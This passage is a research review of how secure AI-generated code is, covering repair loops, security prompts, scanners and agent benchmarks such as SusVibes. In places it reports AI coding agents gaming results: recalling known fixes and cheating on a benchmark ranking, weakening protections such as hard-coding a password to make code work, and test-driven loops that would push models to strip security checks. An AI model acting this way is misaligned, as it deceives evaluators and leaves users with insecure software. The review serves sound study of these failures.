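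Functional tests can also work against security. If a model adds the missing login check to the image route, the test above will fail because it sends its requests without logging in. A loop that requires the test to pass would then make the model remove the check. Similarly, a loop that used BaxBench's tests would push a model to write code that accepts `pass1` as a password.

Farinha replaced such values in the tests with ones that follow published sources. With the new values, Claude Code's runs on the manual's requirements prompt produced working, secure code for 20 of 28 applications in FastAPI, up from 15, and for 19 in Flask, up from 16. He designed this comparison after seeing the first results, so it is only suggestive. But it supports deciding, before anyone writes an application's tests, which protections the application needs. For the image route, the test would log in first,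 and a second test would check that a visitor who hasn't logged in can't delete anything.

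## Whether repairs add new flaws, and what happens over many rounds

A repair can introduce new flaws. Repeated repairs make a program safer if each round removes more flaws than it adds, and less safe if the reverse is true. Supporters of repair loops point to alert counts that keep falling, while critics point to experiments in which secure programs became vulnerable.

A repair of the image route can go wrong in this way. To stop path traversal, a model might decide to accept only simple file names:

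```python
name = request.form["name"]
if not re.fullmatch(r"([\w-]+)+\.png", name):
    abort(404)
os.remove(os.path.join(IMAGE_DIR, name))
```

The pattern allows no slashes, so `../app.db` and absolute paths no longer work. But it has one plus sign inside the brackets and another outside, which lets Python split a run of letters into groups in a huge number of ways. If an attacker sends forty letters without `.png` at the end, Python tries every split before the match fails. Each extra letter doubles the work, so a single request can tie up the server. The repair has replaced a path traversal flaw (CWE-22) with an inefficient regular expression (CWE-1333).

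### A simple model of repeated repair

As an illustration, suppose a program has v flaws, and each round removes a share r of them and adds n new ones. The next count is:

next count = (1 − r)v + n

If each repair round removes a fraction r of the existing flaws and adds n new ones, the number of flaws v stops changing when a round removes as many as it adds, which happens at v = n/r. For example, if each round removes half the flaws and adds one, the count settles at 1/0.5 = 2, whatever the starting number.

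| Invented numbers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with many flaws | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Program with no flaws | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 |

The same loop improves the bad program but makes the good one worse. Most of the change comes early in both cases, and extra rounds never bring the count below 2. Getting below 2 requires better repairs, meaning a higher r or a lower n.

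Real loops are less regular. Models probably fix the easy flaws first, so r falls, and n may rise as the program gets longer. Datta and colleagues made a similar measurement by counting the programs that became secure and those that became insecure in each round. In their scanner-guided loop, more programs became secure than insecure in every round.

### New weaknesses after a single attempt

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, looked for new weaknesses in 9,600 programs. They took ten unfinished Python programs, each meant to invite one weakness, from an earlier test of Copilot by Majdinasab and colleagues, and wrote equivalents in Java, JavaScript and Go. Five models completed each program ten times from a plain request, then ten more times with each of three security prompts:

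- Negative example prompting shows the model insecure code and tells it not to write anything similar.
- Task-oriented security preference (TOSP) prompting adds a fixed list of instructions, such as validating input and preventing cross-site scripting. It is a detailed generic prompt.
- Meta prompting first asks the model to write a comprehensive prompt for secure coding, then adds that prompt to each task.

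For comparison, they also fine-tuned (further trained) four of the models on 54 secure examples per language. They checked the code with CodeQL, their own script for Go, and manual inspection.

The table shows how often a new type of weakness appeared, meaning one absent from the plain versions of the same program. It combines cases where the original weaknesses remained with cases where they were gone.

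| Cases with a new type of weakness | Negative example | TOSP | Meta prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 25% | 33% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 13% | 18% | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 28% | 20% | (not tested) |
| Average | 20% | 23% | 20% | 11% |

Each prompt introduced a new type of weakness in about a fifth of cases, and fine-tuning did so in about a tenth. GPT-5, the newest of the five models, did no better than the others.

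Overall, though, the strategies removed more weaknesses than they added. When Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues weighted each weakness by its severity, the total fell by an average of 20% with negative examples, 44% with TOSP, 60% with meta prompting and 80% with fine-tuning. The main exception was JavaScript, where three of the five models wrote more flawed programs when given negative examples. Seeing insecure code may have encouraged the models to copy it.

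Some of the new weaknesses are probably due to chance, because the comparison uses two separate sets of ten programs. If a weakness occurred in 7% of a model's programs whatever the prompt, it would be absent from the first ten and present in the second ten about a quarter of the time. Comparing two sets of plain programs would have shown how large this effect was.

The experiment is also better evidence about prompts than about repairs. Each strategy used a single model call to produce the program, and in the study's printed examples, only the negative example prompt includes earlier code. The other two prompts are closer to requests for a new program.

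#### Which weaknesses appeared and which went away

For four of the five models, the most common new flaw was improper input validation (CWE-20), often as a side effect of code meant to validate or clean input. For Gemini, it was error messages that reveal too much. All five models also added inefficient regular expressions like the one in the image route.

The CWE-20 findings need some caution because, in Java and JavaScript, CodeQL reports this weakness when user data reaches an outside library. One of the printed Java examples has a CWE-20 finding on a line that passes an email address to a parameterized query, the standard defence against SQL injection. A program that handles its input more carefully may therefore still have CWE-20 findings.

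SQL injection was the easiest weakness to remove. All three prompts eliminated it for every model except GPT-5, where the result depended on the prompt. TOSP and meta prompting also removed nearly all unsafe deserialization, in which a program loads data that can run code. Both weaknesses have a simple, well-known fix. Input validation flaws and missing rate limits were much harder to remove, and meta prompting reduced neither by more than half.

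Naming the safe function in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. In a smaller test with three models, the prompt recommended specific tools, such as `secure_filename` for file paths. Total severity fell by 70% to 73% in Python, but the Java results ranged from a 37% fall to a 12% rise.

#### Whether the programs still worked

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to write unit tests and ran them on the plain and the revised programs. The table shows the programs' pass rates, averaged over the five models.

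| Tests passed | Plain request | Negative example | TOSP | Meta prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 92.7% | 91.5% | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Java | 91.1% | 92.1% | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| JavaScript | 95.1% | 88.3% | 87.9% | 85.9% |
| Go | 86.3% | 79.1% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Java programs worked as well as before, and Python programs almost as well. In JavaScript and Go, meta prompting gave the largest security gain of the three prompts but also broke the most functionality. Fine-tuning broke about as much functionality in those two languages. Since the study reports security and test results separately, the share of programs that are both secure and working is unknown.

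### Ten rounds that began with secure code

The best-known evidence that repeated rewriting makes code less secure comes from Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*. They started with ten C and Java programs in which several analyzers and an expert review had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rewrote each program ten times, each time starting from the previous version, and nobody corrected the code between rounds. They did this with each of four kinds of prompt, for a total of 40 rounds and 400 versions.

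After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. The baseline must be an early round, because the original programs had no critical vulnerabilities and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The figure also combines all four kinds of prompt, which had very different results.

| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities found over ten rounds | Critical |
|---|---|---|
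| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Speed and lower memory use | 124 | 37 |
| "Please improve this code to make it better" | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

The three prompts that did not mention security accounted for 90% of the vulnerabilities. In one case, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks in the first round when asked to make a memory function more efficient. These results are a good reason to check security again after any change, but they provide little evidence about security repairs.

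The security prompt led to 38 vulnerabilities in 100 rewrites, or roughly 0.4 per rewrite, compared with 1.6 for the prompt to add new features. In the simple model, this means n was much lower but still above zero. Eight of the 38 were errors in cryptography. GPT-4o often replaced standard library calls with its own versions, or added layers of encryption and validation that did not fit together.

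The experiment shows that a model told to improve secure code may keep changing it until it adds a flaw. It doesn't show how a scanner-guided loop would perform, because Shukla and colleagues used scanners to check for new flaws but never gave GPT-4o the findings. A loop that stops when there are no alerts would also have left the original programs unchanged, since the scanners had found nothing in them.

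Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found a similar pattern in 96 ten-round sequences with GPT-4o. Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of them. The rate was 52.8% for requests to add features and 28.6% for requests to improve security. (The rates for the four kinds of request average 41%, so at least one of these figures is slightly wrong.)

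They then tested three other models, counting only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The share of sequences that got worse was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's because the count was stricter. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the average number of serious vulnerabilities fell slightly over the ten rounds, so repeated rounds don't always make code less secure.

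### Flaws that were there all along

A flaw first reported after a repair may have been there before it. The image route has lacked a login check from the start, so the path traversal fix did not cause that flaw, even if a reviewer notices it only afterward. A scanner can also miss flaws in a program with a syntax error and report them once a repair corrects the error.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) shows how much this distinction can matter. It examines a scanner-guided loop for Terraform, a language that describes cloud infrastructure such as servers and storage. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote the code, and the scanner Checkov tested it against a list of security rules. The models then had up to five rounds to fix the problems that Checkov and a syntax checker found. The data covers 5,968 sequences.

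In 13.8% of the sequences, a rule that had passed in one round failed in the next. This figure can include cases where nothing got worse, because a rule can apply to several parts of a program. For example, if a program has two storage folders and only one is encrypted, the encryption rule passes for one and fails for the other. If the next round changes neither folder, the rule still counts as having passed before and failed afterwards.

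Agyekum and Santos therefore also used a strict count, which includes a rule only if it passed everywhere before and failed everywhere afterwards. The share of sequences with a new failure fell to 3.3%. But the strict count misses real damage. If both folders were encrypted and the model removed encryption from one, the rule would still pass for the other. The true rate probably lies between the two figures.

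The choice of count also changed the comparison between models. When both models had reference documents to consult, a rule went from pass to fail in 33% to 41% of Mistral's sequences, depending on the settings, and in 2% to 5% of Gemini's. Under the strict count, neither model had any cases.

For ordinary code, the most direct way to check whether a repair created a flaw is to examine the previous version. If the flagged lines were already there, or the same attack already worked, the repair did not create the flaw. The flaw still needs fixing, but only a flaw the repair created is a reason to reject the repair.

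### When to stop

#### A limit on rounds

Three rounds is a commonly recommended limit. Shukla and colleagues advise at most three rounds without human review, and Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third. In the Terraform experiment, the average share of rules passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% by round three, reached 83.4% in round four and fell to 82.6% in round five.

That late drop is weak evidence that the fifth round did harm. A sequence ended as soon as its program passed every rule, so the later averages cover fewer and probably harder programs. Checkov results cover 1,878 programs in round three but only 1,029 in round five. A fairer comparison would follow the same programs throughout.

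In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) tested how many repair rounds are useful on functional tasks, such as writing code or translating it between languages. They ran five existing tools or variants of them and a simple chat loop with three models, allowing up to ten repairs. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and very little came after the fifth to seventh. The rate of improvement depended more on the tool and its feedback than on the model. These were not security repairs, so the results support a low limit on rounds mainly as a way to save time and money.

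The right limit also depends on the repair. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports clearer gains when a fix stays within one file than when it spreads across a project. According to *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026), a vague report tends to produce wider changes, and later rounds are then used to undo their side effects. This fits Agyekum and Santos's data, in which rounds where a rule went from pass to fail changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds.

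Stopping the loop as soon as a rule starts to fail would be too strict. In the Terraform experiment, 36.6% of the rules that had started to fail passed again later, usually in the next round. But in 28.5% of sequences, at least one rule switched back and forth between passing and failing. If the same alert returns, the loop could stop or ask a person to look.

#### Keeping the best version

Some loops, such as Lunghi and colleagues' version of FDSP, return the best version of the code instead of the last. In the simple model, this would protect the program that began with no flaws, because the original would remain the best.

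Reporting the best result so far in each round can make a method look better than it is, because that figure can never fall. Agyekum and Santos point out that earlier Terraform studies reported their results this way. If a tool returns its latest version instead of its best one, users may get worse code than the published result suggests.

"Best" also means best according to the checks the loop runs. Chen and colleagues tested a stricter rule with GPT-5-Nano, rejecting any change that led to a new Semgrep finding. No sequence ended with more Semgrep findings than it began with. But a separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the code and found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 20.8% of sequences, compared with 12.5% when nothing was rejected.

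Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged the model to make riskier changes. The evidence is weak, because a difference of 20 sequences against 12 out of 96 could easily be chance. The evidence that the rule failed to prevent hidden damage is clearer. In one case, a request to simplify the code led the model to delete a function that validated input. Semgrep reported nothing, because the database query that used the input was still parameterized.

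The full system also rejects changes that delete protective code or alter too many lines, and returns to the last accepted version after repeated failures. With these rules, hidden problems increased in only 2 of the 96 sequences. The tradeoff was that the model completed only about 77% of the requested changes.

#### Scanning the whole program again

Checking only whether the original alert has gone can miss a flaw that the repair added. The new image route no longer has a path traversal flaw, but it can hang on a long file name. It would still pass that check, as well as a security test that sends `../app.db`.

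*Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) describes the same problem in repairing known vulnerabilities. Usually only one or two exploits are available for each vulnerability, and they can't reveal a different flaw that a failed patch added. The next round may then build on the flawed patch, so the study recommends filtering out suspicious patches before the model tries again.

A full scan should compare individual alerts, not just totals. If a repair removes one alert and adds another, the total stays the same, but the new flaw may be more serious. The loop could also list the checks that the last version passed and warn the model not to break them. Agyekum and Santos propose such warnings but have not tested them.

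## Whether the results hold for coding agents in real projects

Most experiments so far have graded a single function, or a program that a model wrote in one reply. A coding agent can search a project of thousands of files, run the tests, read the errors and start a scanner. Optimists expect this to make prompts and repair loops work better. An agent asked to secure the image route could look up how the upload route stores file names and avoid a fix that breaks deletion. It could also start the application and try `../app.db`.

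Sceptics reply that the flaws that matter in a real project are in its logic, such as the rules for who may delete whose images. A reminder to write secure code doesn't specify those rules, and no scanner has a check for them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* quotes James Wickett, head of DryRun Security, which had three agents build applications. In his experience, agents often leave out security components or make mistakes in authentication logic.

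### Features that people once got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that tests agents on real code. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent and accepting the result with little review.) The current version of SusVibes has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects and covers 79 types of weakness.

Each task starts from a flaw that a programmer wrote and later fixed. The researchers go back to the version just before the fix, and an agent deletes the feature that contained the flaw. A second agent writes a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. A third checks that the request accounts for everything in the fixed version. If it doesn't, the process starts again with a larger deletion. The agent under test then writes the feature from the request.

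The project's existing tests check whether the new feature works, and the tests that developers added with the fix check whether the feature is secure. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both. Five software engineers also reviewed the security tests so that a secure solution could pass without copying the original fix. The average project has 236,000 lines, and the average reference solution changes 175 lines.

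The researchers ran four models in three agent frameworks. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate of working solutions, 57.0%, but its combined rate was only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions failed the security tests. Across all 12 pairings, the combined rate ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

Some of the failures were missing checks, which scanners tend to overlook. In one task, an agent rebuilt the part of a web library that tracks who is logged in. Its code stored a maximum session age but never checked sessions against it, so a stolen login cookie would keep working after it should have expired.

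These rates show that agents often make the same security mistakes as human programmers. Because every task is one that a human programmer had already got wrong, the rates don't measure how often agents write insecure code in everyday work.

#### Three prompts

In the results above, the agent already had a generic security prompt telling it to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues then tried two additions to this prompt with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent received the full list of weakness types (CWEs) and had to choose the relevant ones before writing code. In the other, the prompt named the CWE that the task was designed to test.

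| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Secure, among working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Reminder, and the agent chooses CWEs | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Reminder, and the true CWE | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Having the agent choose the CWEs raised the combined rate by 2.7 percentage points but lowered functionality by 7.0 points. Giving it the true CWE raised the combined rate by 3.3 points and lowered functionality by 1.6 points. With 186 tasks, these gains amount to five or six more secure solutions, which could easily be chance.

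Even when the prompt named the right weakness, nearly three quarters of the working solutions were insecure. The prompt didn't say how to avoid the weakness, so a hint that did might work better. When the agent chose for itself, it picked about seven types of weakness per task and still missed the right one roughly 40% of the time.

Every run included the reminder, so the experiment can't isolate the reminder's effect. Kabanov tested newer models with and without a reminder on tasks from the same benchmark, and the reminder added only 1 to 8 points.

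#### Newer agents on the same tasks

Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, but Endor Labs tests newer agents on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. In Claude Code, functionality rose from 45.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 73.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, and the combined rate rose from 6.1% to 14.5%. In spring 2026, the code editor Cursor with GPT-5.5 had the best combined rate, at 24.0%. Cursor with Claude Fable 5 reached 29.0% in a later snapshot of Endor Labs' ranking, and Endor Labs has since put Claude Fable 5.1 first on both measures.

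Security has improved several times over from a very low start, so Endor Labs' conclusion when it introduced the ranking, that functionality had improved dramatically and security had not, is no longer quite right. But even at 29.0%, most attempts still fail to produce code that both works and is secure.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. The combined rate for Codex with GPT-5.4 rose from 17.3% to 21.8% between two versions of the ranking. Agents that could see a project's history or search the web often looked up the known fix instead of working it out, and Endor Labs found further cheating and scoring errors when it re-examined some strong results. It now excludes tasks from the score if models can recall their fixes.

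### Existing code as a bad example

An agent in a real project reads the code around its task, and that code may be insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy such flaws. They chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where someone had once made a memory error, and removed the code there. They then gave the agent the same task in two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. A solution counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old error no longer crashed it.

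When the prompt didn't mention security, the five agents wrote secure code less often if the similar code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, secure solutions | Similar code is secure | Similar code is insecure |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 91% | 42% |
| Generic reminder | 100% | 68% |

One sentence about best practices raised the rate in the insecure projects by 26 points, far more than reminders did in Kabanov's test. But this measure is less demanding, because it checks for one known error and tests functionality only by whether the project compiles. Sun and colleagues also had three agents build new web back ends, which they evaluated with full functional tests and live attacks. The reminder substantially raised the combined rate for every agent in this experiment too.

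The reminder didn't stop agents from copying flaws. About a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions in the insecure projects still had the error. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and code style widened the gap between the two versions for all five agents. Many developers would consider that instruction good practice, but it carries a risk in a project with old flaws.

Sun and colleagues also tested a simple form of self-critique. After an agent had written a vulnerable solution, they asked it whether the code contained any bugs. The three agents they questioned named the right bug in 64% to 76% of cases. Unprompted, agents mentioned the bug in only 0% to 12% of their closing messages on vulnerable solutions, depending on the agent. A separate review may therefore reveal bugs that agents would otherwise leave unmentioned. But the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable,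 so the result doesn't show how often the same question produces false alarms. It also doesn't show whether the agents would have fixed the bugs properly.

### Replaying the mistakes of agents

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications, written almost entirely by Claude Code or the app builder Lovable, and examined a random 200 of those that were online. AI auditors searched for flaws, and two of the researchers checked by hand whether each one was exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, and 91% of the 200 applications had at least one.

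The results partly support the sceptics. The largest group of flaws, at 29%, was broken access control, meaning missing or incomplete checks on who may do what. It affected 64% of the applications. In one project, an agent added a key check to a new set of routes but left 11 older ones open. Another agent got around an error in the login service by writing a user's password into the code. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 of the flaws to fixes of this kind, in which an agent weakened a protection to make something work.

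They then tested what would have prevented such flaws. For 15 flaws in three applications, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked Claude Code for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the flaw came back. They compared eight setups, running each one three times per flaw, for 360 runs. With a plain request to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the flaw returned in 40% of runs.

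A revised version of the study reports 1,680 runs with GPT-5.6 models. The table shows how much, in percentage points, each change to the setup altered the share of runs in which the flaw returned.

| Change to the setup | 360 runs | 1,680 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for code that is ready for production | −27 | −14.8 |
| Install a security skill | −18 | −13.8 |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | −22 | −1.9 |
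| Give detailed technical instructions | +16 | +20.0 |

Asking for production-ready code was the most effective change in both experiments, but its benefit was about half as large in the bigger one. The benefit of asking for a review almost disappeared. Each setup had only 45 of the 360 runs, and the models were newer, so either chance or the change of models could explain the difference.

A request for production-ready code doesn't mention security, but it probably helps because many of the flaws were shortcuts, which an agent has less reason to take in code that is going live. One agent had left a to-do note in place of the password check in a login route, and another had disguised login tokens with a reversible encoding that it described as good enough for a demo.

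According to Deng and colleagues, the detailed instructions made the code less secure because the agents followed them literally and relied less on their own judgment about security. The instructions gave technical details of the feature, not security advice, so the result isn't evidence against weakness-specific hints. But it does suggest that a longer, more expert-sounding prompt doesn't necessarily lead to safer code.

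Using a stronger model also solved only part of the problem. In the 360 runs, replacing Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.7 reduced flaws caused by missing knowledge from 60% of runs to 13%, but flaws caused by prioritizing a quick result rose by 27 percentage points.

### Why the two studies disagree

Zhao and colleagues found that extra security prompting barely helped, while Deng and colleagues found that a few words in the prompt could prevent many flaws. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

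The tasks probably matter most. Deng and colleagues replayed mistakes that agents had made in young applications, often by cutting corners, which a prompt can tell an agent not to do. SusVibes asks for features in mature projects where the risk is easy to overlook. A request for production quality will not help an agent that doesn't realize a password check can reveal which usernames exist through tiny differences in response time.

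New applications also rely on the framework for much of their security. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web application from prompts that left the security choices open. Both agents met about 84% of the main security requirements, which Ong and Vikati attributed mostly to the frameworks. Andročec's 400 applications, where a generic prompt reduced scanner findings by about a third, were also new. In some SusVibes tasks, by contrast, the agent has to write part of a framework, including the protection that other programmers will rely on.

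The outcome measures also differ. Deng and colleagues counted whether one particular flaw came back and ran no functional tests, so an agent that avoided the flaw but broke the feature could count as a success, whereas on SusVibes it would count as a failure. The choice of measure affects how large the improvement appears in Zhao and colleagues' results. When the agent chose the relevant CWEs, the share of tasks with a working but insecure solution fell from 45.2% to 35.5%, but the share with a working and secure solution rose by less than 3 points because many solutions stopped working.

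Finally, Zhao and colleagues measured what a hint adds to a generic security reminder, whereas Deng and colleagues measured what a change adds to a plain request. If a reminder already achieves most of what prompting can, there is less left for a hint to improve.

The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A light prompt seems able to stop an agent from leaving out protections it can already implement, but neither study shows that such a prompt can make an agent detect a subtle risk in a large project.

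### A repair loop on three web applications

In *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code*, Cheng tested a repair loop on whole applications. These were three versions of a course management platform, written in PHP, JavaScript and Python, with logins, user roles, file uploads and an audit log. At the start, all 37 functional tests passed and all 26 security tests failed, including six that concerned access control.

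For each failing security test, ChatGPT-5 or GLM-5 received the test and some of the code, explained the problem, and wrote a patch. The system then reran that test and every functional test. The model had one attempt in the single-pass version, while the iterative version allowed a second if the first failed. For the second attempt, the model also received more of the code if its first answer had referred to files it hadn't seen.

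| Flaws fixed without breaking a functional test | One attempt | Up to two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 8 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 8 of 26 | 20 of 26 |

The second attempt more than doubled the number of successful repairs, and the patches broke only three functional tests in total. This is encouraging because the loop fixed access control and session problems as well as flaws that have a standard replacement. But the second attempt also included more of the project's code, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from trying again and how much came from the extra code.

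Whether the models saw the right code probably mattered a lot. After one attempt, 36 flaws remained across the two models, and in 32 of these cases the model had changed the wrong part of the code. The models could edit only the files in the prompt. A coding agent can search the whole project, so it might avoid many of these errors.

The model in the loop could also read a test that someone had already written for each flaw, which ordinary users usually don't have. The repair only had to pass that same test, so a patch that blocked only the tested attack would have counted as a success. Cheng also could not measure how often the repairs added new security flaws, because every security test was failing at the start and none could get worse. The results show what a loop can do when a test already identifies the flaw, but a scanner alert usually gives the model much less guidance.

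### Scans and reviews built into the tools

Some coding agents now include these methods. Since October 2025, GitHub's Copilot coding agent has scanned its own changes before handing them to a developer. It runs CodeQL on the new code, checks new packages against a database of known vulnerabilities, and looks for passwords and keys left in the code. It then tries to fix the problems it finds, without the developer having to set up a repair loop.

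Anthropic added self-critique with a security-specific prompt to Claude Code in August 2025, as the `/security-review` command. The model examines the latest changes for flaws such as SQL injection, cross-site scripting and faulty access checks, and the developer can then ask for fixes. Anthropic also offers a version that reviews proposed changes automatically on GitHub.

A list of these features doesn't show how much safer the finished code is. The closest evidence comes from experiments on similar steps. CodeQL caught only about a third of the insecure programs in the comparisons by Firouzi and Ghafari and by Le and colleagues, so code can easily pass the CodeQL check in GitHub's agent and still have flaws, especially in access control. The package check may be more dependable, since it only looks up known vulnerabilities. It also addresses a side effect that Andročec found, where a security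 prompt led agents to install more packages with published advisories.

The evidence for the review command is mixed. When Sun and colleagues asked agents about their vulnerable solutions afterwards, the agents named the bug in about 70% of them. But in Deng and colleagues' larger experiment, adding "review your changes" to the original request hardly helped. A review may work better as a separate step than as an instruction given before the agent builds the feature. Running the same agent on SusVibes with and without the separate review would test this and show how many working features the fixes break.
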